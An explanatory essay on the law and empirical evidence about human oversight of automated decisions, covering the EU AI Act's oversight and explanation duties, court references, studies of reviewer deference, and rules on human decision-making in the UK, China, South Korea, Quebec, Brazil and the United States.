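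*Article 26*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The first three overlap with the test for meaningful human involvement under the GDPR. "Support" could matter because a competent reviewer may still have no time to do the job, but the article doesn't define the term and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

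The bank must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep any system logs under its control for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. As a financial institution, the bank meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

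One paragraph of the Act comes much closer to Article 22. When police run facial recognition on recorded footage to find a suspect, they may not rely solely on the output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. But it covers only adverse decisions, so it does not reflect an objection to all machine decisions about people.

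### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the amendment of 8 July 2026 postponed them because technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
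| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The Act also exempts any high-risk system put on the market before the duties apply, until its design changes significantly. The amendment's recitals extend this exemption to further units of the same type and model. A scoring model first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to a second bank in 2029 free of the oversight duty, if its design hasn't changed significantly. The exemption has no end date for private lenders, but public authorities such as employment offices would have to comply by August 2030.

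The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers of AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The requirement for competent overseers in Article 26 remains, but it too starts only in December 2027.

### A right to an explanation

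The AI Act does give individuals one right, under *Article 86* in the European Commission's edition, to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. It must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

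The AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer studies a credit score, reads the file and refuses the loan, the applicant may have a right to an explanation under the Act even though she has none under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already provides similar rights. This is convincing for fully automated refusals, since the Court of Justice's phone contract ruling already requires an explanation for those, but less so for decisions in which a person really took part, where the GDPR leaves a gap.

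The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right to explanation in Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. But the article gives people no right to contest the decision or to ask for a human. An applicant who learns that her age counted against her has to find another law that forbids this.

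It is also unclear when the right takes effect. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so it may have little practical effect until December 2027.

### Phone bills and expert reports in Bulgaria

The first questions about Article 86 to reach the Court of Justice came from a dispute over phone bills. The telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer, FB, for unpaid amounts that it had calculated automatically. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). The Sofia court asked whether FB could find out which algorithm had produced the invoices, and whether a court could demand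 the source code. It also asked whether a human judge must be able to review an automated decision in real proceedings, and whether lawyers or senior judicial officers of "high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a company uses an automated system of this kind.

Article 86 was a weak basis for these questions. The law firm Covington pointed out in *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the article would not apply until August 2026. A program that adds up monthly charges may not be AI, and billing isn't an obvious match for any use in Annex III. FB also already had a human judge, because Yettel had gone to court. Much of the dispute was about ordinary consumer law, such as whether Yettel could base its early termination charge on the standard monthly fee when FB had agreed to a lower promotional one.

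The Sofia court sent another reference in the same dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice dismissed it as manifestly inadmissible in December because the Sofia court had not given enough information about why it needed the answers, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

In a separate reference, the same court asks how much human checking is enough. In a dispute between two insurers, a court expert used software to help write his report and checked its calculations against his own knowledge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* suggests borrowing the SCHUFA test and asking whether the court "draws strongly on" output that neither the judge nor the expert produced. Under that test, the expert's signature would do very little to show that the human checking was sufficient.

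One of the Sofia court's questions refers to a "right to human oversight of important decisions" under Article 86, but that article grants only a right to an explanation. The wording suggests that at least one court expected a law on AI to include a right to human oversight.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Whether oversight protects the applicant depends on what reviewers do when the program is wrong. Much of the evidence on this is discouraging, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, goes too far when it objects that the Act relies on oversight although there is "no evidence that it actually works".

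The experiment closest to the bank example is in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, others from one that its designers had made fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

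Wilson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In their experiment, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, they chose candidates of different ethnic groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The candidates were equally qualified, so following a biased recommendation didn't mean picking a visibly worse candidate. The bias appeared only across many decisions, so a reviewer who considers one case at a time may never see it.

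These results don't show that people defer more to machines than to other people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants in the Netherlands the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the result held in a final experiment with 1,345 civil servants. A reviewer who defers to a program might defer just as readily to a senior colleague, and replacing the program with a person would then not solve the problem.

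The best evidence in favour of review comes from a child-protection hotline in the United States, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault caused the hotline's risk tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had other information about the family, much more than participants in most experiments see.

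Letting people override a program can also do harm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have done, while the other 10% did better. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human review will reduce accuracy more as programs improve.

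### More acceptance, less accuracy

People may welcome human review even when it makes the result worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in *Putting a Human in the Loop* by asking 292 online participants to choose between an algorithm's recommendations and those of an equally accurate person for a prediction task. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Overall, participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised this share by 7 percentage points.

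But participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, so although having a human in the loop increased uptake of the algorithm, it made the decisions less accurate. Participants were making predictions in an online task, and an official deciding on someone's benefits may take more care. Still, the study shows why public trust in a system with human review is poor evidence that the review works.

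If human reviewers often make decisions less accurate, a law that requires them is easier to justify on moral grounds than as a way to reduce errors. This doesn't show that lawmakers acted on moral grounds. They may have believed that reviewers catch mistakes, as the aim of Article 14 suggests, and been too optimistic.

### What an override rate can and can't show

Regulators often can't run experiments on a company's staff, but they can ask how often reviewers change the program's output. The best-known figure comes from Poland, where from 2014 a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Officials could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Niklas later cited as reasons the officials' lack of time, their fear of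 supervisors and their belief that the computer was objective.

A rate of 0.58% sounds like proof of rubber-stamping, but by itself it proves little. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The first part is the useful overrides, and the second is the harmful ones. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 cases, and reviewers in both wrongly change 0.5% of correct outputs.

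| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate (*e*) | 2% | 20% |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 50% | 5% |
| Errors caught | 100 of 200 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 49 of 9,800 | 40 of 8,000 |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 149 | 1,940 |

The override rates are nearly the same, but Office B makes 13 times as many wrong decisions. A regulator who examined only the overrides would miss this, because about 67% of them are justified in Office A and 71% in Office B, which makes Office B look slightly better. The difference is in the outputs that reviewers confirmed, so a regulator has to check a sample of those.

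A high override rate isn't a good sign in itself. In Office A, reviewers introduce more errors than they remove if they wrongly change more than about 1% of correct outputs. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers, and found that managers who more often overrode the test's recommendations hired worse employees on average.

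We could judge the officials' oversight from the Polish figure if we knew how often the computer was wrong. Officials can't have corrected more profiles than they changed, so if 10% of the profiles were wrong, they corrected at most 5.8% of the errors, which would be very poor oversight. If only 0.6% were wrong, they could have corrected nearly all of them. But the error rate is hard to establish because an unemployment profile has no obvious correct answer to check against. Officials could also influence a profile without overriding it by helping a jobseeker rephrase his answers, which the override rate would not capture.

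### Who takes the blame

Ben Green is the most influential critic of oversight rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore make matters worse by legitimising flawed and controversial algorithms. An agency that would struggle to defend a biased program can point to the official who has the final say.

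*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what can happen to that official. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over. If a bank employee has 84 seconds to check each refusal and misses a mistake, her employer can blame her and leave the program and the workload unchanged.

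The AI Act is partly open to these objections. Besides oversight, providers must meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management, so they can't legally excuse a bad system by adding a reviewer. Article 26 places its duties on the deployer as an organisation, not on its employees, but it doesn't stop a bank from disciplining an employee. Article 14 also lets providers leave some oversight measures to the deployer, so a provider may be able to pass on part of a problem that it could have fixed in the design.

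Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review its case. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the information. But it would also delay useful systems, and an agency often could not get good evidence about reviewers without first trying the system on real cases.

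### Making review work better

Defenders of oversight can reply that most organisations have barely tried to do it well. Training is the usual suggestion, and some evidence supports it. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status. This improvement was small compared with the effect of the biased recommendations.

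Limits on workload are easier to check. If reviewers had to spend ten minutes on each file, the bank with two reviewers and 600 refusals a day would need about 15 reviewers, or would have to review fewer cases and admit that the rest are automated. Many companies would dislike both options because they would lose much of the saving from the software.

The most promising idea is to test reviewers with planted errors. Airport security already does this when software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A bank could add 100 faulty refusals to its reviewers' work, without letting any reach a real applicant. Reviewers like those in Office A would catch about 50, and those in Office B about five, so the test would distinguish two offices with almost identical override rates. Ten planted errors would be too few, because although Office B's reviewers would catch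 none about 60% of the time, one or two lucky catches could make them look better than they are.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching images for objects missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing loan files is a different task, but people checking a very accurate program could also miss more of its mistakes, because they find so few that they stop expecting them. Articles 14 and 26 don't require planted errors.

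Even a good test covers only errors visible in a single file, such as an income missing a zero. If a program gives everyone from one ethnic group a slightly lower score, each refusal may still look reasonable. The bank has to compare refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups to detect the bias, and a reviewer can't do that from one file.

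## How laws outside the EU reserve decisions for people

Outside the EU, lawmakers have taken three approaches to automated decisions. Some laws allow companies to decide by machine as long as they provide safeguards. Others give people a right to refuse a machine's decision or have it reviewed, which helps only those who use it. A few leave a decision to someone in a particular role, such as a doctor or a judge, whatever the affected person wants. These last rules look most like a moral aversion written into law, though lawmakers may have wanted to protect the training and legal authority of doctors and judges.

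### The UK replaces the ban with safeguards

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as national law. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions made since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

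A British bank can now let a program refuse a loan without relying on a contract, a law or the applicant's consent. It must tell her about the decision, let her respond to it, have a person intervene if she asks, and let her contest the result. She has lost fairly little, because a bank that used the old contract exception already had to provide most of these safeguards. The change matters more when the company has no contract with the person. In the EU, a credit agency like SCHUFA needs a national law to authorise its scoring if lenders rely heavily on the scores. A British agency needs only the safeguards and an ordinary legal basis for using the data.

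The British Act still bans solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, with two exceptions. A company may make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or a law requires it and there is a substantial public interest. The Act therefore places tighter limits on a program that considers an applicant's illness than on one that infers from her spending that she is unreliable. Someone with a moral aversion to machine decisions might well object more to the judgment about her character. The rule depends on the kind of data, which suggests that lawmakers were worried about discrimination and privacy.

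### What counts as human involvement in Britain

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. EU law has a similar test, but only in guidelines and court rulings. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A minister can declare, with Parliament's approval, that a certain kind of review does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. This power could give companies certainty, but it would also let a government approve a weak form of review.

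The UK's data protection regulator, then called the ICO, consulted on draft guidance in spring 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) sets out five criteria for human reviewers. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have authority to change it, understand the system and its limits, and take the relevant data into account. She should do this for every decision about a person, because spot checks would leave some people's decisions unreviewed.

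Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that employers often told the regulator their recruitment software only supported human decisions, when there was often no meaningful human involvement.

The draft also treats a shop's automatic refusal of a payment card as a human decision, because the business chose in advance which cards to accept. By the same logic, when software rejects every lorry driver without a licence, the decision would be a human one. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that designing a system doesn't count as human involvement. The same logic would also cover a simple credit score, which applies rules that people fixed in advance, adding points for a steady job and subtracting them for a missed payment.

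The regulator tries to separate these cases by whether the system evaluates the person. In its example of a lettings platform, the software makes "a judgement about the person" when it rates her as a higher or lower risk. This test is close to the one in the French law of 1978, which was whether a decision appraised someone's conduct. The distinction fits the aversion reading better than anything else in the British rules, because it makes being judged the thing that matters. But the regulator doesn't present it as a moral principle, and the safeguards still apply only if the effects are serious.

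The draft guidance was not yet final in November 2026, when *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026) described it and a code of practice on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Regulations that came into force in May require the code, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). A new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's work in September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026).

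### Police and intelligence services

The Act has separate rules for the police. If telling a suspect about an automated decision would harm an investigation, the police can withhold all the safeguards, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and be meaningfully involved in doing so. Unlike someone applying to a bank, the suspect doesn't have to ask for this review, probably because he can't object to a decision he doesn't know about and somebody has to look for mistakes on his behalf.

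The standard for the intelligence services is much lower. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have changed the result therefore meets the standard even if they confirm it without reading it. These decisions may be among the most serious a state makes, and lawmakers who thought it wrong for machines to judge people would hardly have applied the weakest rule here.

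The regulator's account of the new law also sounds more like ordinary risk management than moral principle. *What is ADM?* (ICO, 2026) lists quicker decisions, more consistent decisions and growth for small companies among the benefits of automation. The risks it lists include opaque processing, discrimination, errors that spread quickly and harm to vulnerable people. It comes closest to dignity when it warns about stereotyping, in which a pattern that holds for most of a group may be wrong about one of its members. A more accurate program would at least reduce that problem.

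### The right to refuse in China and South Korea

China's *Personal Information Protection Law* (National People's Congress, 2021) took effect in November 2021. If an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, Article 24 lets them request clarification and refuse a decision made only by automated means. As written, this right is stronger than the European one in one respect, because it has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so a borrower who clicked "agree" at the start could still refuse.

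However, the article doesn't specify what happens after a refusal. A refusal implies that a person must take part in the decision, but the text doesn't require that person to have any particular authority or to consider anything new, so a clerk who repeats the program's answer might be enough.

The rest of Article 24 is about fairness to consumers. Automated decisions must produce fair and impartial results, and companies may not use them to treat customers unreasonably differently on price. Companies that send personalised marketing must also offer a version that isn't personalised or an easy way to decline it. If a shopper pays more than her neighbour for the same hotel room, a lower price would settle her complaint. Because the right to refuse appears alongside these rules, it looks more like consumer protection than a statement about who may judge people.

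South Korea added a right against solely automated decisions to its privacy act in 2023. The right has applied since 15 March 2024, according to the law firm alliance Ius Laboris. The English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* covers decisions made by a "completely automated system". People can request an explanation of any such decision, but they can refuse the decision only if it significantly affects their rights or duties.

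A loan applicant in South Korea can't refuse an automated decision that rests on consent, a legal provision or the needs of a contract, and a lender will usually be able to point to one of these. She can still ask why the program turned her down. The EU has similar exceptions, but a company that relies on a contract or consent there owes the applicant human intervention.

Where the right applies, Korean law requires the company to drop the decision or take steps such as having a person process the case again, unless it has a compelling reason not to.

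Lawmakers set stricter limits on government. APC, an international network that campaigns on internet rights, cites Article 20 of a 2021 law on public administration, which lets authorities act through fully automated systems except where they have discretion. A program can issue a fixed fine but can't decide whether someone deserves leniency. This resembles the German rule for public authorities and raises the same doubt about its purpose. However, the right to refuse in the privacy act doesn't cover these automated decisions, so a citizen who objects to the program itself has to use the ordinary appeals against government decisions.

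### A member of staff in Quebec

Quebec's law deals more directly than the others with the problem that many people never learn a program has made a decision about them. A 2021 reform known as Law 25 added section 12.1 to the *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (Légis Québec, 1993), and the section has applied since September 2023. A business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing must tell the person so by the time it informs her of the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her what personal information it used, what reasons and main factors led to the decision, and that she has the right to have the information corrected.

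The business must then let her submit observations to a member of staff "who is in a position to review the decision". The section applies even to decisions without a serious effect, so it would cover an online shop's automatic refusal to let a customer pay later for a pair of shoes. But it doesn't let her prevent the automated decision, and it doesn't expressly oblige the member of staff to change anything or even to reply.

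Quebec's rule is therefore mostly a right to be heard, which is close to the reason the European Commission gave in 1990. Quebec's lawmakers also required that a member of staff do the listening. That requirement, like the Commission's proposal, could reflect a principle or just the limits of software at the time.

### Brazil removes the human

Brazil's general data protection law of August 2018 let people request a review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests. That December, a presidential measure removed the requirement that a natural person carry out the review. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision and the veto stood. The government argued that mandatory human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable, and that it would harm the assessment of credit risk and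 so the supply of credit.

A Brazilian bank can answer a request for review with another program. If the second program runs the same calculation on the same data, it will give the same answer. If it takes into account the applicant's explanation that a debt on her record belongs to someone with the same name, it may correct the error faster than a tired employee would. That would satisfy an applicant who only wants a better decision, but not one who thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide her case without a person involved.

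Brazil's law gives people a right to have an automated decision reviewed, but not a right to have a person review it. Congress tried to keep the requirement for a human reviewer, but the president vetoed it. Because the veto was based on costs to business, it is weak evidence that Brazilians in general don't mind machine decisions.

### California lets companies choose the remedy

Rules from California's privacy agency on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules cover decisions about housing, jobs, education, health care and lending, although a separate exemption excludes much of the data that banks hold. They apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person can interpret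 the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

People can in principle opt out of the technology, but a company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

The *AI Accountability Agenda*, a set of proposals from the office of Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes a woman whom a scoring algorithm rejected as a tenant in 2021. She sent references from two landlords showing 16 years of rent paid on time, but she was refused again and told that nobody could override the algorithm's decision. She sued for discrimination and eventually settled. Under California's rules, a large landlord would have to let such an applicant either opt out or appeal to someone with the power to accept her references.

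Under California's rules, an employer doesn't have to offer applicants an opt-out from hiring software if it uses the software only to assess how well they could do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Article 22 has no such exemption for accurate software. California's regulators evidently thought that evidence of the software's quality could answer an applicant's objection, at least in hiring.

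### Doctors and insurers

Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has barred health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

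A patient doesn't have to request this and can't waive it. The insurer gets no exception even if it proves that its software is more accurate than its doctors. In these respects the law is much stricter than Article 22, and at first it seems to be the clearest example of lawmakers refusing to let a machine decide.

The history of California's 2024 law suggests that it doesn't stem from a moral aversion to AI. Long before insurers used AI to deny care as medically unnecessary, California allowed only qualified health professionals to do so. An insurer couldn't give the job to an accountant, and the 2024 law made clear that it couldn't give it to software either. The law has no exemption for accurate software, but this is less remarkable given that medical licensing is always categorical. An amateur who diagnoses better than most doctors still can't practise medicine, and nobody attributes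 that to a moral aversion to amateurs.

The law also requires a doctor only for refusals. Software may approve a treatment on its own, so a patient whose scan it approves has no complaint under the law, even though a machine made the decision. Insurers save money when they refuse care, and a program can refuse thousands of requests in an afternoon. A doctor takes longer and can lose their licence. California probably wanted to protect patients from wrongful refusals and used a profession it already trusted to do so.

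Markey's proposed Right to Override Act would protect professional judgment even more explicitly. It would require hospitals and health plans to let staff override AI decisions, and would protect workers who disagree with an AI recommendation. The agenda's example is a cancer nurse with fifteen years' experience who knew that an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was wrong. She could ask a doctor for permission to ignore it but risked punishment if she was mistaken, so she followed the alert and drew the patient's blood unnecessarily. A human was involved throughout, but the nurse was not free to act on what she knew.

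### Judges and juries

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a risk score that a judge had used in sentencing Loomis. The score came from a program called COMPAS, which estimated how likely he was to offend again. Loomis objected that he couldn't properly examine how the program worked, and that it relied on data about groups rather than about him. As Huq recounts, the court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that the program had used only public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could dispute or explain them.

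But the court also held that a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Huq concludes that a human judge must remain involved in the decision.

This goes further than a ban on solely automated decisions, because a judge could consider the whole file carefully and still break the rule by giving the score too much weight. It is milder than the French ban of 1978, because the judge may still take the score into account. It is also hard to enforce, because a judge only has to explain that she would have reached the same sentence on other grounds, and nobody can easily check whether this is true.

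The court was cautious because COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. This serious objection applies to people too. A judge who considers a young man with two earlier convictions dangerous is relying on what she has seen other young men do. But she can also notice something about this defendant that isn't on the form. If she is there because she sees more than the program does, a program that took in everything she sees would weaken the argument for having her decide.

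Loomis could not find out how a program that influenced his sentence worked, while the Austrian customer in the phone contract case won an explanation over 10 euros a month. The contrast suggests that American law has no strong objection to machines judging people.

The right to a jury is much older and stronger. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives people accused of serious crimes the right to a jury trial. Huq argues that if the state can't replace jurors with a judge, it certainly can't replace them with a machine. He adds that a machine might violate this right by finding facts that raise a sentence above the legal maximum.

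The argument is legally sound, but it also shows that the right to a jury isn't about machines. A defendant who insists on a jury is rejecting a decision by a judge, who is human and usually knows more law than the jurors. A jury is meant to place ordinary citizens between the accused and the state, a role that neither an official nor a computer can fill. Defendants can also give up the right, and most American convictions come from guilty pleas, without a jury.

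Huq finds a closer match in the constitutional guarantee of due process, which generally includes some kind of hearing. He thinks a hearing is hard to make sense of unless a natural person listens to or reads the arguments. In 2020 he knew of no direct challenge to algorithmic tools on this ground, perhaps because the tools formally only assisted human officials.

### Would any human do?

One way to tell whether a law reflects an aversion to machines or respect for a profession is to ask whether it would let an unqualified person decide instead. California's insurance law would not, which suggests respect for a profession. The right to a jury does let unqualified people decide, but the reasons for it are political and exclude judges as well as machines.

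Markey's proposed No Robot Bosses Act would, according to his office's summary, prohibit employers from "primarily relying" on automated systems for decisions such as hiring, firing and promotion. This is stricter than Article 22, since an employer could break the rule even if a manager took some real part in the decision. Because the ban covers hiring, it could apply even to a decision in the applicant's favour, as in Bygrave's example of the successful applicant who finds it demeaning that a test decided. Managers need no licence, and if a mediocre manager may make these decisions while an employer may not rely primarily on an excellent program, competence can't be the whole explanation.

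The agenda's own reasons are more mixed. They include surveillance, injuries caused by the pressure to work faster, and decisions that workers can't see or challenge. Its example is a 63-year-old army veteran who delivered parcels and was dismissed by automated email. When he appealed, he got more automated emails. His story ends, "There was no human to appeal to." He may have wanted a fair look at his record, which a better program could in principle provide, or he may have felt that after years of work somebody owed him a conversation. The bill would meet both wishes, since it also requires employers to evaluate their systems and let workers appeal to a human. It was still a proposal in 2026, so it shows what some American politicians want rather than what the country has accepted.

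### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 that lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines, a decision normally reserved for a licensed professional.

A state could loosen human review of such a system in stages. For example, a physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample. Human review would work like a junior doctor's probation, ending when the results are good enough.

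This would be a sensible way to introduce a low-risk service, and it might help people who can't easily see a doctor. But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare mistakes. A program that made a serious error once in every 100 patients would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the first 500 without one. At one error in every 1,000 patients, the chance would be about 61%. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but a drug that can kill would need a much longer probation. The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error, which they may not.

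Probation of this kind is hard to square with the idea that patients are owed a human decision on principle, since that would apply to later patients as much as to the first. Utah's pilot doesn't refute the idea, however, because someone who objects to machines deciding sentences or dismissals may not mind one renewing a prescription. Utah and California also conflict less than they seem to, because Utah lets software grant something the patient asked for, while California stops it from taking something away. Both states let software approve more readily than refuse, although a wrong prescription can also do harm.

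### The laws compared

The table shows the law at the end of 2026. Most of these rules give a person the right to request something, but California's insurance law binds the insurer even if the patient doesn't know the law exists.

| Law | Trigger | What the person can demand | Must the reviewer be human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2025 Act (in force) | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Information, a chance to respond and contest, human intervention | Yes |
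| China, Article 24 (in force) | Automated decision with a significant impact | Clarification, or refusal of a decision made only by machine | Implied but not stated |
| South Korea, privacy act (in force) | Completely automated decision; refusal requires a significant effect | Explanation, or refusal unless consent, law or a contract applies | Not always; the company may drop the decision instead |
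| Quebec, section 12.1 (in force) | Any exclusively automated decision by a business | Reasons, correction of data, a chance to submit observations | Yes, a member of staff |
| Brazil, data protection law (in force) | Solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | Review | No |
| California, privacy rules (main duties from January 2027) | Technology replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions such as hiring | Yes, on appeal |
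| California, SB 1120 (in force) | Insurer denies, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | No request needed | Yes, a licensed professional |
| *State v. Loomis* (binding in Wisconsin) | Risk score used in sentencing | A sentence that the score did not determine | Yes, a judge |
| US jury right (in force) | Serious criminal charge | Trial by jury | Yes, fellow citizens |
| No Robot Bosses Act (proposed) | Employer relies primarily on an automated system | Appeal to a person | Yes |

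## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, half of them from people entitled to the money. A clerk would get 6% of the claims wrong and a machine 2%, with errors equally common among entitled and unentitled claimants. The clerk would wrongly refuse 300 people a year, and the machine 100. Should a claimant still be able to insist that a clerk decide?

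### Dignity

The simplest argument for saying yes has two premises:

1. A machine that judges a person treats her as an object.
2. It is wrong to treat a person as an object.

If both are true, the machine wrongs the claimant however accurate it is.

The second premise goes back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as a means. Huq cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court used a similar idea to strike down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane. The court reasoned that the state would be treating the people on board as objects. But humans would have given and carried out that order. If people can also treat others as objects, the first premise needs a reason to think that machines always do.

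Huq thinks a human decision may be harder on the claimant than an automated one. In a mass welfare system, she may get a few minutes with a powerful stranger who discusses her flaws, ranks her and perhaps dislikes her. She avoids this when a machine decides. He mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. The example gives his view some support, but Woebot's users chose to use it, and it has no power over their income.

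A defender of the dignity argument can reply that the clerk, unlike the machine, was capable of recognising the claimant as a person, which is why we blame a rude clerk. But it's hard to see why the machine's incapacity is itself insulting. A bathroom scale can't respect anyone either, and few people feel degraded by it. If anyone has insulted the claimant, it is the people who put the machine there, and whether they did depends on their reasons. An office that automates because the machine makes a third as many mistakes shows more concern for claimants than one that automates because it thinks they aren't worth a clerk's time. This version of the dignity argument condemns some uses of machines, but not machine judgment in itself.

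### Being heard

A second argument is that people have a claim to take part in important decisions about them, and that only a human can hear what they have to say.

Huq doubts the first premise in cases where taking part wouldn't change the result. American law comes closest to recognising such a claim when it lets criminal defendants represent themselves, but courts restrict that right tightly. Most defendants choose a lawyer instead, so Huq thinks the law really protects the free choice of a representative. He suspects that the demand for a human listener may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. But he admits in a footnote that he may have no complete answer to the view that a state can claim its citizens' allegiance only if it lets them take part. This gap matters because people who value participation for its own sake are likely to hold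 a view like this.

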